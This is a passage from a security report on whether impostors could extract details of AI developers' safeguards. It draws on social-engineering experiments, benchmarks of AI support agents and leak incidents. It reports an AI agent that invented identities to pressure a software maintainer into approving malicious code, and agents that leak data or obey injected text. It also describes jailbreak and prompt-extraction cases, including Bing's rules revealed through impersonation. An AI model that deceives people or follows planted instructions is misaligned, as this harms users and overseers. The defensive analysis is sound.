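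Other proposals would take the decision away from the employee. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Authentication for Data Subject Rights Enforcement* (Hansen and Büttner, 2024) proposes that independent identity providers vouch for requesters using electronic identity cards. Gladis and colleagues suggest a central office that would issue each person a limited number of single-use tokens for access requests, making it harder to write to hundreds of companies. They acknowledge that criminals would have a strong incentive to attack it. Pavur and Knerr propose a simpler change, in which regulators would promise not to punish companies that refuse a suspicious request in good faith. This would reduce companies' fear of punishment without making it harder for honest people to get their data.

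### From personal data to safeguards

Much of the same pressure applies to questions about AI safeguards. The EU's code of practice gives signatories 14 days to answer a downstream provider, about half the month allowed under the GDPR, and the AI Act, like the GDPR, provides for fines. The code's reference to a model's "limitations" is as open to dispute as "reasonable measures" is.

The best fixes for false data requests do not work for questions about AI safeguards, because they depend on the data having a rightful owner. A company can send a code to the customer's known address and be fairly sure who will read it. None of the people who ask about a filter's design own it, so the developer has to judge whether an outsider needs the information and will keep it safe. Proof of identity does not establish either, since a genuine doctoral student with a university address could still pass the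 details on. The victim of a false access request may also discover it if the organisation replies to their own address as well, but nobody receives a warning when an invented company asks about a filter.

In other respects, developers are in a stronger position. People are entitled to nearly all the data held about them, so an impostor who passes the identity check receives nearly all of it. No customer or researcher has a similar right to the full design of a filter, and a developer can give everyone the same limited answer. Hundreds of organisations may hold data about one person, but only the developer and a few partners know how its filters work, so an impostor has far fewer places to ask. The disclosure rates in these experiments therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a developer would reveal a filter's design. The experiments do show that staff with a legal duty to answer often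 skip or weaken an identity check, even when a good one is available.

One study came closer to the situation of an AI developer asked about its safeguards, because it asked companies about their procedures instead of personal data. In December 2021, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities posed as members of the public and emailed many companies to ask how they handled access requests. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests*, the researchers wanted to learn, among other things, whether websites were verifying people's identities effectively. Goodwin's *The Princeton University Data Access Research* (2022) notes that the emails were not formal access requests but still demanded an answer within the legal time limit. Many recipients doubted that the emails were genuine. Ethical concerns halted the study, so it did not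 establish how many companies would describe their checks to a stranger.

Someone may be able to learn about an organisation's defences by requesting their own data under their real name. Singh and Cobbe explain that the reply is sometimes a raw extract from a database, and that the column names can reveal more than the contents. In one example, a web search for the column names identified the e-commerce software that the company used. A column for failed logins shows that the company records them, and one for approvals suggests that staff check transactions by hand. Singh and Cobbe use these examples to illustrate a risk, and did not measure how often it leads to an attack.

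An AI developer could make the same mistake if it stored filter scores with each user's account and exported them unedited, because the column names might show which filters had examined the user's messages. Singh and Cobbe propose supplying all the personal data the law requires, but replacing the internal column names with plain descriptions and leaving out details of the software. The company must not use these changes to hide or play down data it would rather not disclose.

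## Experiments on support staff and AI support agents

Researchers and contest organisers have tested how often employees help callers who ask for details such as which antivirus program their company uses. The law obliges companies to answer written access requests, but not these phone calls.

### Phone calls to university staff

Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2016), in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, had four students phone 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The callers said that the researcher's computer was sending spam and asked the researcher to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. One or two weeks earlier, some departments had received a leaflet about phone scams and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify all requests.

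| Group | Followed the caller's instructions |
|---|---|
| No warning | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Warning one week before | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Warning two weeks before | 6 of 11 (55%) |

Bullée and colleagues conclude that warnings work only in the short term, but their groups were so small that one person's decision moves the result by nine percentage points. They also counted anyone who could not remember the warning as unwarned, so the warned groups include only people who had paid some attention to it. The six who complied after two weeks remembered the warning but did not apply it to the call.

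The experiment left out secretaries and support staff, who handle most calls from strangers, and it tested whether people would run a program rather than answer questions. A larger study, *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), tested disclosure among 3,000 people at a university who did not know about the study in advance. It found that a faked caller number made them significantly more likely to reveal their Social Security number.

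### The DEF CON contests

The closest measured parallel to a stranger asking an organisation about its security is a contest that began in 2010 at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. Contestants phone real companies in front of an audience and try to collect facts, called flags, from a fixed list. The flags include the company's antivirus program, its operating system version, the type of badge that opens its doors and the firm that collects its rubbish. The companies do not know they are taking part.

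Social-Engineer's *The DEF CON 24 Social Engineering Capture the Flag Report* (2016) describes a year in which all the targets were information security companies. The organisers asked companies to volunteer and none did, so they chose 14 by open nomination and voting, generally looking for firms of Fortune 500 size or larger. The 14 included Cisco, IBM, Symantec and Palo Alto Networks. The organisers picked 14 contestants from more than 150 applicants and randomly assigned each one a company. Many of the contestants had never made a social engineering call. They had three weeks to research their company from public sources and then 25 minutes to phone it.

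Each flag had a points value. By phone, a caller earned 8 points for learning whether the company used a virtual private network (VPN), 10 for the name of its antivirus program, 16 each for the badge type and the exact operating system version, and 26 for persuading an employee to open a web address of the caller's choosing. A flag found through public research was worth half as much, and a caller could score the same flag again with another employee.

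The contestants earned 4,352 points in 160 completed calls and 1,698 points for their research. Halving the call total to 2,176 puts both on roughly the same scale, so public sources yielded more than three-quarters as much as the calls. The comparison is rough, because the research score also included points for a well-presented report and the call score included repeats, but it suggests that much of what a caller could get from these companies was already online.

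Callers obtained every applicable flag at least once. The report also ranks the companies, but the ranking is a poor measure of their security, because a company's score depended on the skill of its one assigned caller and several companies avoided giving up flags because nobody answered the phone. Social-Engineer describes some refusals but doesn't count them. One employee refused to talk after failing to find the caller in the staff directory, and another looked up the caller's supposed company and found it was fake.

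The report on the first contest, *Social Engineering Capture the Flag Results* (Hadnagy, Aharoni and O'Gorman, 2010), does count refusals. It covers 135 calls to 15 companies. Fourteen of the companies gave away at least one flag, and the staff of the fifteenth were too busy to talk. Only 11 employees, at seven companies, resisted at all, even though the organisers counted mere impatience as resistance. Callers got round this resistance by phoning again and reaching someone else.

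Repeated calls can get an answer even from a well-trained workforce. Suppose that 90% of employees would refuse to answer a certain question and that each decides independently. A caller who reaches 11 of them, about the average number of calls per company in the 2016 contest, has a 1 − 0.9¹¹ = 69% chance of finding someone who answers. Employees can lower that chance by telling each other about suspicious calls. During that contest, one company told all its staff in a bulletin that DEF CON was attacking the firm.

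Later contests produced similar stories but less data. Stefan Wintermeyer, a reporter who watched the 2025 contest, estimated that about 30% of the calls failed quickly. In *Vishing*, he reports that eleven teams called Fortune 500 companies with many branches, and that one team took two minutes to reach the subject of a company's security cameras, which had been offline for three weeks. At the August 2026 contest, some callers posed as auditors, or as business partners who needed to satisfy compliance requirements. OneSource's *What DEF CON 34's social engineering challenge revealed about trust*, a company blog post by a spectator, describes employees who explained their security training to the caller and then answered questions about what the company does when a laptop is stolen. Posing as an auditor or a partner with compliance requirements is the pretext most like a false compliance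 inquiry to an AI developer, but the post gives no success rate for it.

### Callers run by software

A human caller can hold only one conversation at a time. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model connected to a phone line could do the same work. "Vishing" is voice phishing, or deception by phone. They paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company. The system, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, called each person three times. In one of those calls, it tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number, all fictitious. The participants did not know that the callers were machines.

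Four groups of 60 received increasingly strong warnings.

| What the secretaries had heard beforehand | Disclosed the secret |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 77% |
| Do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 58% |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 38% |
| The company has already suffered attacks by phone | 33% |

About 61% of the people asked for the chief executive's number gave it, compared with 44% of those asked for a password. Of the 116 people who disclosed nothing, 48 never refused outright but offered to pass the caller to a colleague or suggested emailing the company's general address, and the system hung up.

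The steady fall from 77% to 33% is good evidence that specific warnings help. Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages do not carry over to a real office. A paid role-player loses nothing by leaking an invented password, and may assume that the exercise is about being helpful on the phone.

Automated callers have since joined the DEF CON contests. In 2024, two experienced human callers competed against an AI system, according to IT Brew's *DEF CON's vishing competition shows off social engineering tricks* (2024). A separate event in 2025 was for AI callers only. Wintermeyer reports that they often took several seconds to reply, that one insulted the person it had called and that others kept repeating a question, but one persuaded an employee to open a web address. In that year's main contest, human callers had to try pretending to be an automated survey, and many employees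 cooperated, so sounding human may not be essential.

An AI agent has also tried to deceive a real person without being instructed to. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing an agent on a hacking task when, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

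### How a compliance desk differs

None of these experiments reports results for a compliance desk. A desk at an AI company would differ from the people who took these calls in some ways that make it more likely to reveal sensitive details and in others that make it less likely.

A compliance desk should do better in some respects. Contest callers catch people unprepared and speak to them for a few minutes, whereas a compliance officer usually gets written questions and has days to look up the sender, consult a colleague or paste in an approved answer. In 2016, the employees who checked the staff directory or the caller's company were the ones who refused, and a desk can make such checks routine. The information contest callers sought was also harmless by design, because the organisers banned questions about passwords and financial data. An employee who tells a stranger that the office has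 a cafeteria might still guard a filter's threshold carefully.

In other respects the desk is more exposed. Hadnagy and colleagues found that the biggest obstacle for callers who got through was that the employee did not know the answer. Compliance officers know the answer or can find out, because that is their job. The contests also forbade callers to use threats or fear, but a false customer can naturally mention a legal deadline, since the EU's code of practice sets one. Contestants had two or three weeks for research and less than half an hour on the phone, while a serious impostor could spend months building a convincing company.

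The contests also had no honest callers for comparison. A company that gave nothing away might have trained its staff well, or its staff might be just as unhelpful to real customers. To find out which, a developer could have real customers and impostors ask its own support desk the same questions, then compare the replies. This would also show how many honest inquiries a stricter procedure turns away.

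### AI agents that do the answering

AI agents now handle many of the questions that once went to call centres, and researchers can put the same question to an agent hundreds of times. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested agents this way at the software company Salesforce. They built two imitation companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers, and gave the agents tools to search all of each company's records. Most of the test covered ordinary sales and support work, but they also asked the agents 240 questions per company about things the agents should not reveal. These fell into three categories: other customers' personal details and orders, internal performance figures, and confidential company knowledge, which is the closest of the three to information about safeguards and included unpublished pricing strategies and internal procedures.

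The right response was to refuse, and another language model judged whether the agent did. With the standard instructions, agents almost never refused. Huang and colleagues then added explicit instructions to refuse requests for sensitive information. The table gives results for five of the nine models, each acting as an agent for the company that sold to businesses and responding to a single message. "Tasks" means two ordinary kinds of customer question.

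| Model | Refusals, standard | Refusals, added instructions | Tasks done, standard | Tasks done, added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 18.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

Even the most cautious agent failed to refuse more than a third of the sensitive questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that protecting confidentiality clearly reduced the amount of work completed, but for single messages this was true mainly of the most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and of GPT-4o. The other seven models' completion rates fell by less than one percentage point, stayed level or rose. The reduction was clearer in longer conversations, where seven of the nine models completed less work with the added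 instructions. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate fell from 26.1% to 15.1%. Most models also refused less often in longer conversations, which is worrying because a patient impostor could keep a conversation going.

An agent that did not refuse may still have leaked nothing, because it may have searched for the answer and failed to find it. The near-zero scores are also weaker evidence of the models' judgement than they seem, because the agents had access to everything and no explicit rule about what to withhold. A new employee in that position might well answer too.

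Newer models still try to send sensitive information to the wrong people. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models on 41 office tasks in a simulated company, three times each. In 249 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer (11%), the agent tried to send sensitive data, such as a confidential score for how likely a customer was to leave, to someone who should not have it. The simulation blocked every message and recorded the attempt. Many of the tasks tested for other kinds of mistakes, so the rate is probably higher than 11% on tasks that carried a real risk of a leak.

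In these tasks the agent was working for an employee, so most of the leaks were mistakes rather than successful deceptions. But outsiders could influence the agent too. In one task, a customer falsely claimed in a support ticket that the company had approved a 20% credit, which staff had refused. Across the test, agents relied on planted text of this kind in 266 runs. An AI developer's support agent is vulnerable in the same way if it reads incoming tickets, because anyone can write one.

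Sadon and colleagues also checked that models could not do well just by refusing. Some tasks had a twin with a legitimate request, where refusing counted as a mistake, and completed work was recorded separately. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Nova Pro and Gemini 4 Argon committed violations of any kind least often, in 22% to 24% of runs, but Nova Pro did the task correctly in only 30 runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 88 of 123.

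When an impostor actively tries to deceive an AI agent, the agent's model and instructions make a large difference. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 played fraudsters who messaged personal AI agents to get money or login details. On 160 tasks in Chinese, the fraudster succeeded against GPT-6 in 17% of cases and against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 84%. Safety instructions cut the fraudster's successes against an agent running GPT-5.4 from 29 tasks to one. But when the fraudster also added text ordering the agent to ignore its rules, a method called prompt injection, it succeeded in 45% of tasks despite the safety instructions.

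Agents rarely checked who was writing to them. Every model verified fewer than a third of the claims it could have checked, and agents that checked did not always resist. Without safety instructions, DeepSeek-v4 checked the most and still lost 75% of the time, while GPT-6 checked 14% of claims and lost least often. The stakes in He and colleagues' test were money and passwords, which models may guard more carefully than a description of how a filter works.

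Refusing without checking can also turn away legitimate requests. In one case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents recognised an impostor's email as social engineering and refused to comply. Neither seriously considered that the message might be genuine, and they had no way to find out, because they could check identities only through the same platforms that an attacker might have taken over. A genuine regulator with an urgent question could have received the same refusal.

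### What an agent has access to

An AI agent's answers draw on what its model learned in training, the instructions it receives, the documents and records it can open, and the conversation. A filter's threshold is stored outside the model that talks to customers. If none of the agent's sources contains the threshold, nobody can get it from the agent under any pretext.

The evidence from human staff supports the same conclusion. Call-centre staff in the first DEF CON contest kept many facts secret only because they did not know them. But one employee who could not answer a question about software offered to check the manager's computer. An AI agent with a broad search tool can look up what it does not know in seconds. In Huang and colleagues' test, the agents could search all 29,101 records of the company that sold to businesses. If the software had limited each conversation to the participating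 customer's records, an agent could not have disclosed another customer's orders, whatever its instructions said about confidentiality.

A support agent needs some internal information to be useful, so a developer cannot keep everything from it. To explain a suspension, for example, the agent has to know the reason, but the developer can give it a short category, such as "suspected fraud", instead of the investigator's notes. An agent that lacks the details may make some up. False claims about actions or records were the most common violation that Sadon and colleagues found, in 290 runs. An invented description of a filter might waste an attacker's time, but it could also lead a bank that asked in good faith to rely on a safeguard that does not exist.

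## Reported incidents: impostors, bribed staff and leaks from trusted programmes

Reported incidents show what real attackers took risks to get, whereas in experiments the researchers choose what the impostor asks for. Success rates cannot be estimated from these incidents, because the press rarely learns of attempts that fail quietly or succeed unnoticed.

### A false ChatGPT user

In May 2024, a source that OpenAI considered credible told OpenAI that a hacking group was emailing the company's employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes the group, which security researchers track under that name, as a suspected China-based adversary. The senders posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support. Opening the attached file would have shown what looked like a list of ChatGPT error messages while malware started running in the background. The malware would have let the group control the computer,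 take screenshots and copy data.

The group used the support pretext to get employees to open a file, not to ask about safeguards. An employee's computer might have held filter documentation or only unrelated files, and OpenAI does not state what the group wanted. The security company Proofpoint, which had described the campaign that May, thought the group was probably seeking non-public information about generative AI. It inferred this largely from the targets, fewer than ten people who all seemed to be connected to one American AI organisation.

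OpenAI contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that existing security controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. The group had also written to personal accounts, about which OpenAI gives less detail. The attempt is well established, since Proofpoint had examples of the emails, but the link to China is less certain. Although OpenAI had good reason to publicise an attack it had stopped, five months passed between the tip and the disclosure, which Fiegerman (2024) reported on 9 October in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*.

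OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the email campaign. Among other things, their users asked how to name an attachment so that email systems would not block it. OpenAI concluded that the model had given them no capability they could not have got from public sources.

### Forged police requests

Impostors have had more success with emergency data requests, which police make without a court order. In March 2022, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had responded to forged requests in 2021 by giving hackers customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, and neither company confirmed the details. Snap also received a forged request, but Bloomberg could not establish whether Snap had provided any data.

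Discord, the chat service, confirmed that it had answered a forged request. It told the security journalist Brian Krebs that its staff had checked the police account behind the request and found it genuine, and learned only later that a hacker had taken it over. A better check of the sender's address would not have helped. Sending a code to the address on file, which works against false access requests, would also have failed because the hacker controlled the account.

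In November 2024, the FBI warned American companies that criminals were using hacked government email addresses to send fraudulent emergency requests, and that it had seen more forum posts about the method since August. One seller offered government email accounts along with help in making the requests. The FBI also described a forged request that PayPal turned down. It did not estimate how many requests succeed, so the warning shows that accounts are being sold but not on what scale.

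Wired reported in December 2025 that an impostor had used the name of a real officer at the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, to request customer data from Charter Communications, an American cable and internet company. An employee replied within minutes with a customer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address. A member of the group responsible claimed similar success with many large technology companies, but hackers have a motive to exaggerate, so the documented request is better evidence than the claim. Wired also reported on the sale of accounts on a portal that companies use to screen out fake police requests. A buyer would already have the portal's approval.

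The impostors in these cases obtained personal data to find, harass or extort particular people. If an AI developer fell for the same pretext, it might hand over a user's conversations and perhaps a record of which ones its monitoring had flagged. The record would reveal something about the monitoring, but much less than a description of its rules. An impostor who took over a regulator's email account could ask for far more, since the EU's AI Office is entitled to a developer's unredacted safety framework. No such case appears to be public.

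### Bribed and compromised support staff

Attackers can bribe support staff instead of deceiving them. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid a small group of support workers outside the United States to copy customer data from its systems. The data included names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and the last four digits of Social Security numbers, but not passwords or the private keys that control customers' funds. According to Coinbase, the criminals wanted a list of customers they could contact while pretending to be Coinbase.

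This case is unusually well documented because Coinbase described it to customers, investors and state authorities. It told the authorities in Maine that the breach affected 69,461 people and began in December 2024. The company had noticed some of the workers looking at data without a business reason and dismissed them. It told investors that it connected those events to a single campaign only after the criminals emailed on 11 May to demand $20 million. Coinbase refused to pay and instead offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to arrests. It estimated the total cost of the incident at $180 million to $400 million.

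Coinbase said the stolen material also included some internal documents, including ones about its customer service and account management systems. These count as details of security posture here because they may explain how staff check a caller's identity or when they pass a case to an investigator. But the criminals do not seem to have sought the documents for their own sake, and the securities filing mentions them in a single phrase, which is too little to judge how useful they would be to another attacker.

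Discord reported a similar incident on 3 October 2025. It said that someone had compromised one of its outside customer support suppliers and was trying to extort money from Discord. The intruder got names, email addresses, messages to support staff, limited billing details and a small amount of corporate material, such as training documents and internal presentations. About 70,000 users may also have had photos of their identity documents exposed. Some of them had sent the photos to appeal against a decision about their age, so Discord's process for correcting a safeguard's mistakes had also created a collection of valuable documents that could be stolen.

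Discord confirmed the breach, but its scale and method are disputed. The hackers claimed to have more than two million photos, and Discord said they had inflated the number to get a ransom. The hackers also told reporters that they got in through the account of an outsourced support agent. Discord named the supplier as 5CA, which said that its own systems had not been hacked and that human error might be to blame.

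| | Coinbase | Discord |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Bribed support workers | Outside support supplier |
| Main target | Customer data, for fraud and ransom | Customer data, for ransom |
| Internal material taken | Documents on support and account systems | Training documents, presentations |
| What remains uncertain | Value of the internal material | Scale, and how the intruder got in |

AI developers also outsource support, and these cases suggest that an attacker seeking any kind of data may also collect internal documents. Identity checks on customers would not have prevented the theft at Coinbase, because the people who took the data were allowed to open it. Limiting what each worker could see would have reduced the loss but slowed support, since a worker who cannot see a customer's balance or history has to pass more questions to someone else.

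### Security vendors with early warnings

Microsoft's Active Protections Program closely resembles the vetted access programmes of AI developers. Since 2008, it has told selected security vendors about flaws in Microsoft's software shortly before the company releases a fix, so that they can prepare their products to detect attacks. The programme is a better guide than the support breaches to what might happen to details of AI safeguards, because an attacker can exploit a description of an unfixed flaw more directly than a customer's address.

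In March 2012, attack code for a flaw in the Windows remote desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website within days of the fix. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had discovered the flaw, recognised data from his confidential report in the code. In May, Microsoft announced that it had removed a trusted partner, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. The leak from a trusted partner is therefore well established, but Microsoft did not explain publicly how the material reached the website or whether anyone at the partner intended it to.

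A leak is less certain in the case of the July 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The suspicion rests mainly on the timing:

- In May, a researcher demonstrated the original flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin and gave the details to Microsoft.
- On 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, members of the programme received information about them, according to Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, which ran the contest.
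- On 7 July, attackers made the first attempts that Microsoft later identified.
- On 8 July, Microsoft released its first fixes, which turned out to be incomplete.

Attackers could not have studied the fix the day before its release to work out what it repaired, as they often do. Childs thought a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation. The timing also fits a leak from elsewhere or a group finding the flaws independently. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China. Bloomberg reported that the company was investigating whether the programme had leaked, but Microsoft did not publicly confirm that it had.

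Microsoft still changed the programme, telling Bloomberg in August 2025 that some members would no longer receive working exploit code. They would instead get a general written description at the same time as the fix. The change applied to companies in countries that require them to report software flaws to the government, including China. Chinese rules in force since 2021 give companies two days to report flaws in their own products, and outside experts worried that members might also be pressured to pass on what Microsoft told them. Sharing details with such a partner could be unsafe even if it had been honest about its identity.

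The new rule lowers m, the earlier formula's term for how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who gets a description instead of working code still has to build the attack. The rule also makes it harder for the affected vendors to test whether their products detect an attack, since they have no example of one. If the attackers never needed the programme, Microsoft has weakened its partners' products without any benefit.

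### An academic with a personality quiz

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, obtained Facebook data through a real academic, the University of Cambridge psychologist Aleksandr Kogan. Kogan's company offered a personality quiz as a Facebook app, which about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends. Facebook later estimated that as many as 87 million people might have been affected.

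In 2018, Facebook stated that Kogan had obtained the data "in a legitimate way" and broken its rules only by passing it on. He replied that his app's terms had allowed him to transfer and sell the data, and that Facebook had never objected. On either account, Facebook gave out the data and relied on a written rule to control what happened to it next. When a newspaper reported the transfer in December 2015, Facebook removed the app and asked those involved to certify that they had deleted the data. Press reports in March 2018 indicated that copies had survived.

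The data was certainly transferred. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the people whose data it collected, some of whom had been told that the app would not take their names. It is far less clear how much the data helped in the political campaigns it was collected for. In most of these cases, it is much easier to prove that a secret got out than that it made an attack work.

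An AI developer that shares safeguard details with academics can verify that an applicant works at a university, but that check would not have helped Facebook with Kogan, who did work at one. The developer can, however, let a researcher test a filter on the developer's servers without handing over the design, so there may be no file to pass on. Facebook's app system, by contrast, delivered copies of the data that Facebook could not take back.

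### The unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview

The most recent case involves Project Glasswing, an Anthropic access programme with few members. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through Glasswing, it offered the model to Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and other large companies, along with about 40 further organisations, so that they could test and secure their own systems.

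Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. The report relied on documents and one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story.

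One member of the group had credentials from contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group combined these with a guess about where the model was located online. The forum post *tymoteusz's shortform* quotes Bloomberg's explanation that the group based its guess on the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps several leading developers train their models, had revealed that format.

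This breach is an example of the mosaic effect. A supplier might mention the seemingly trivial format of a web address in an ordinary technical reply, but here the format became useful to someone who already had credentials and knew that a new model existed. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach had needed only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

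The reports do not explain why credentials issued for evaluation work also gave access to a restricted model. If they are accurate, the system relied partly on outsiders not knowing the model's address. A separate check of each person's permission for each model would have stopped the group even if Anthropic had published the address. Such a check would follow Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Permissions, unlike filter thresholds, can be made to work like a key, so there is less excuse for relying on obscurity to protect them.

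The group gained use of the model, but there is no sign that it learned how the safeguards worked or what data Anthropic had used in training. According to SiliconANGLE, Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape detection by Anthropic, which suggests that its members expected the company to monitor for such tasks and adapted without knowing the details. By their own account, this caution kept them from the most dangerous uses of the model, but it may also have helped them stay unnoticed.

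Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Two days after the first story, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group still had access. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco) described the investigation as ongoing and the extent of the access as unclear.

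There appears to be no public account of how the investigation ended, so it is unknown when Anthropic shut the group out, whether the claim about other models was true and whether the company found anyone else using the same route. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but the claim that its intentions were harmless comes from a person with an interest in saying so.

David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. With that many people, even a small risk per person would make a leak likely. If 2,000 people had access and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. But the contractor had reached Anthropic's models through an evaluation company, so a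 shorter list of participating companies might not have prevented the leak. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. The incident makes that more plausible but is not evidence that it happened.

Secret details about Mythos had also leaked without an impostor. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Fortune first learned of the model from details that a security lapse had left in a publicly accessible database.

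### Has anyone obtained a filter's design by asking?

No public case appears to show an outsider obtaining the design of an AI developer's filter through a compliance inquiry, a support request or an application to a vetted programme. The closest example involved a chatbot rather than an employee. In February 2023, Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, posed as an OpenAI developer to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which disclosed its confidential rules. Another student, Kevin Liu, had already obtained the rules by a different method. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that they were genuine and called them part of "an evolving list of controls".

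Von Hagen learned details of a safeguard by using a false identity. But these details were rules the model was instructed to follow, of a kind that Anthropic now publishes, and they did not describe a separate filter or its threshold.

Other leaks have exposed more technical material without anyone having to ask for it. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In June 2025, Business Insider found thousands of pages of documents from Scale AI, a supplier of training data, that anyone with a link could open, so a saboteur or competitor interested in training data would not have needed a pretext to read them. Some were confidential instructions for Scale's projects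 for Google and other developers.

### Why the silence is weak evidence

According to The New York Times, OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the 2023 break-in but decided not to tell the public because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. The incident stayed out of the news for more than a year. A company could also keep quiet about an employee who revealed too much to someone posing as a customer.

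The way the other cases became public gives a further reason for caution.

| Case | What brought it to light |
|---|---|
| SweetSpecter emails | An outside tip, then OpenAI's decision to publish |
| Forged police requests | Journalists' sources, then the FBI |
| Coinbase | A demand for money |
| Discord's supplier | The company's statement during an extortion attempt |
| Microsoft's partner, 2012 | Attack code on a public website |
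| Suspected SharePoint leak | Attacks on customers' servers |
| Cambridge Analytica | Journalists, later helped by a former employee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A person who spoke to Bloomberg |

In nearly every reported case, somebody demanded money, attacked a visible target or talked to a reporter. An impostor who got a useful answer to a security questionnaire would have no reason to do any of these things, and the employee who replied would notice nothing unusual. If the impostor later got a harmful request past the filter, the developer might find the request in its records, but could not tell from them whether the impostor had used a leaked description of the filter or patient guessing.

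The law also makes some leaks much more visible than others. Coinbase had to notify the people whose data the criminals took, and as a listed company it had to tell investors about an event that might cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. A description of a filter contains no personal data, and a leak of one would rarely affect a company's accounts immediately. Leaks of customer data are therefore overrepresented in case reports, and would be even if attackers were equally interested in safeguards.

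A rough calculation shows that the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no leaks have happened. If n leaks have happened and each independently has a chance d of becoming public, the chance that none does is (1 − d)ⁿ. Suppose that false inquiries had exposed filter details 15 times across the industry. The last column assumes that someone initially thought 15 such leaks and no leaks were equally likely.

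| Chance that a leak becomes public (d) | Chance of hearing about none of 15 | Remaining belief in 15 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 32% |
| 20% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

If only one such leak in 20 comes to light, the silence should lower that person's belief from 50% to about 32%, which leaves the question open. If half of them come to light, the silence should settle it. These figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of such leaks comes to light, but their nature suggests that it is low. Leaks are also unlikely to be fully independent, because one employee's confession or one seller on a criminal forum could expose several at once.

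The lack of reports is equally weak evidence that companies are hiding a problem. Employees may be refusing impostors' inquiries or giving answers too general to be useful. Attackers may also seldom ask, because trial and error may take less effort than posing as a bank for weeks.

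## Tests of what inside knowledge is worth to an attacker

Developers have some evidence on whether the answers would be worth an impostor's effort. They have given government testers far more information than a compliance desk would give a stranger, and have described what the testers found with it.

### Government tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published that September, describes about a year of work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their testers tried to get harmful material past the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4, both before and after release. Anthropic gave them:

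- the architecture of its safeguards and a record of known weaknesses
- its detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging replies
- live scores from the classifiers
- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet in service
- versions of its models with anything from no protection to full protection.

The testers found several ways past the classifiers. Some were universal jailbreaks, which work for many harmful requests instead of just one, and some exploited features of Anthropic's particular defences. Anthropic patched or retrained its classifiers in response to most of the findings. It restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that method but not others like it. The company says that the documents helped testers choose where to look "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses", and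 that the live scores sped up discovery, but it doesn't say by how much.

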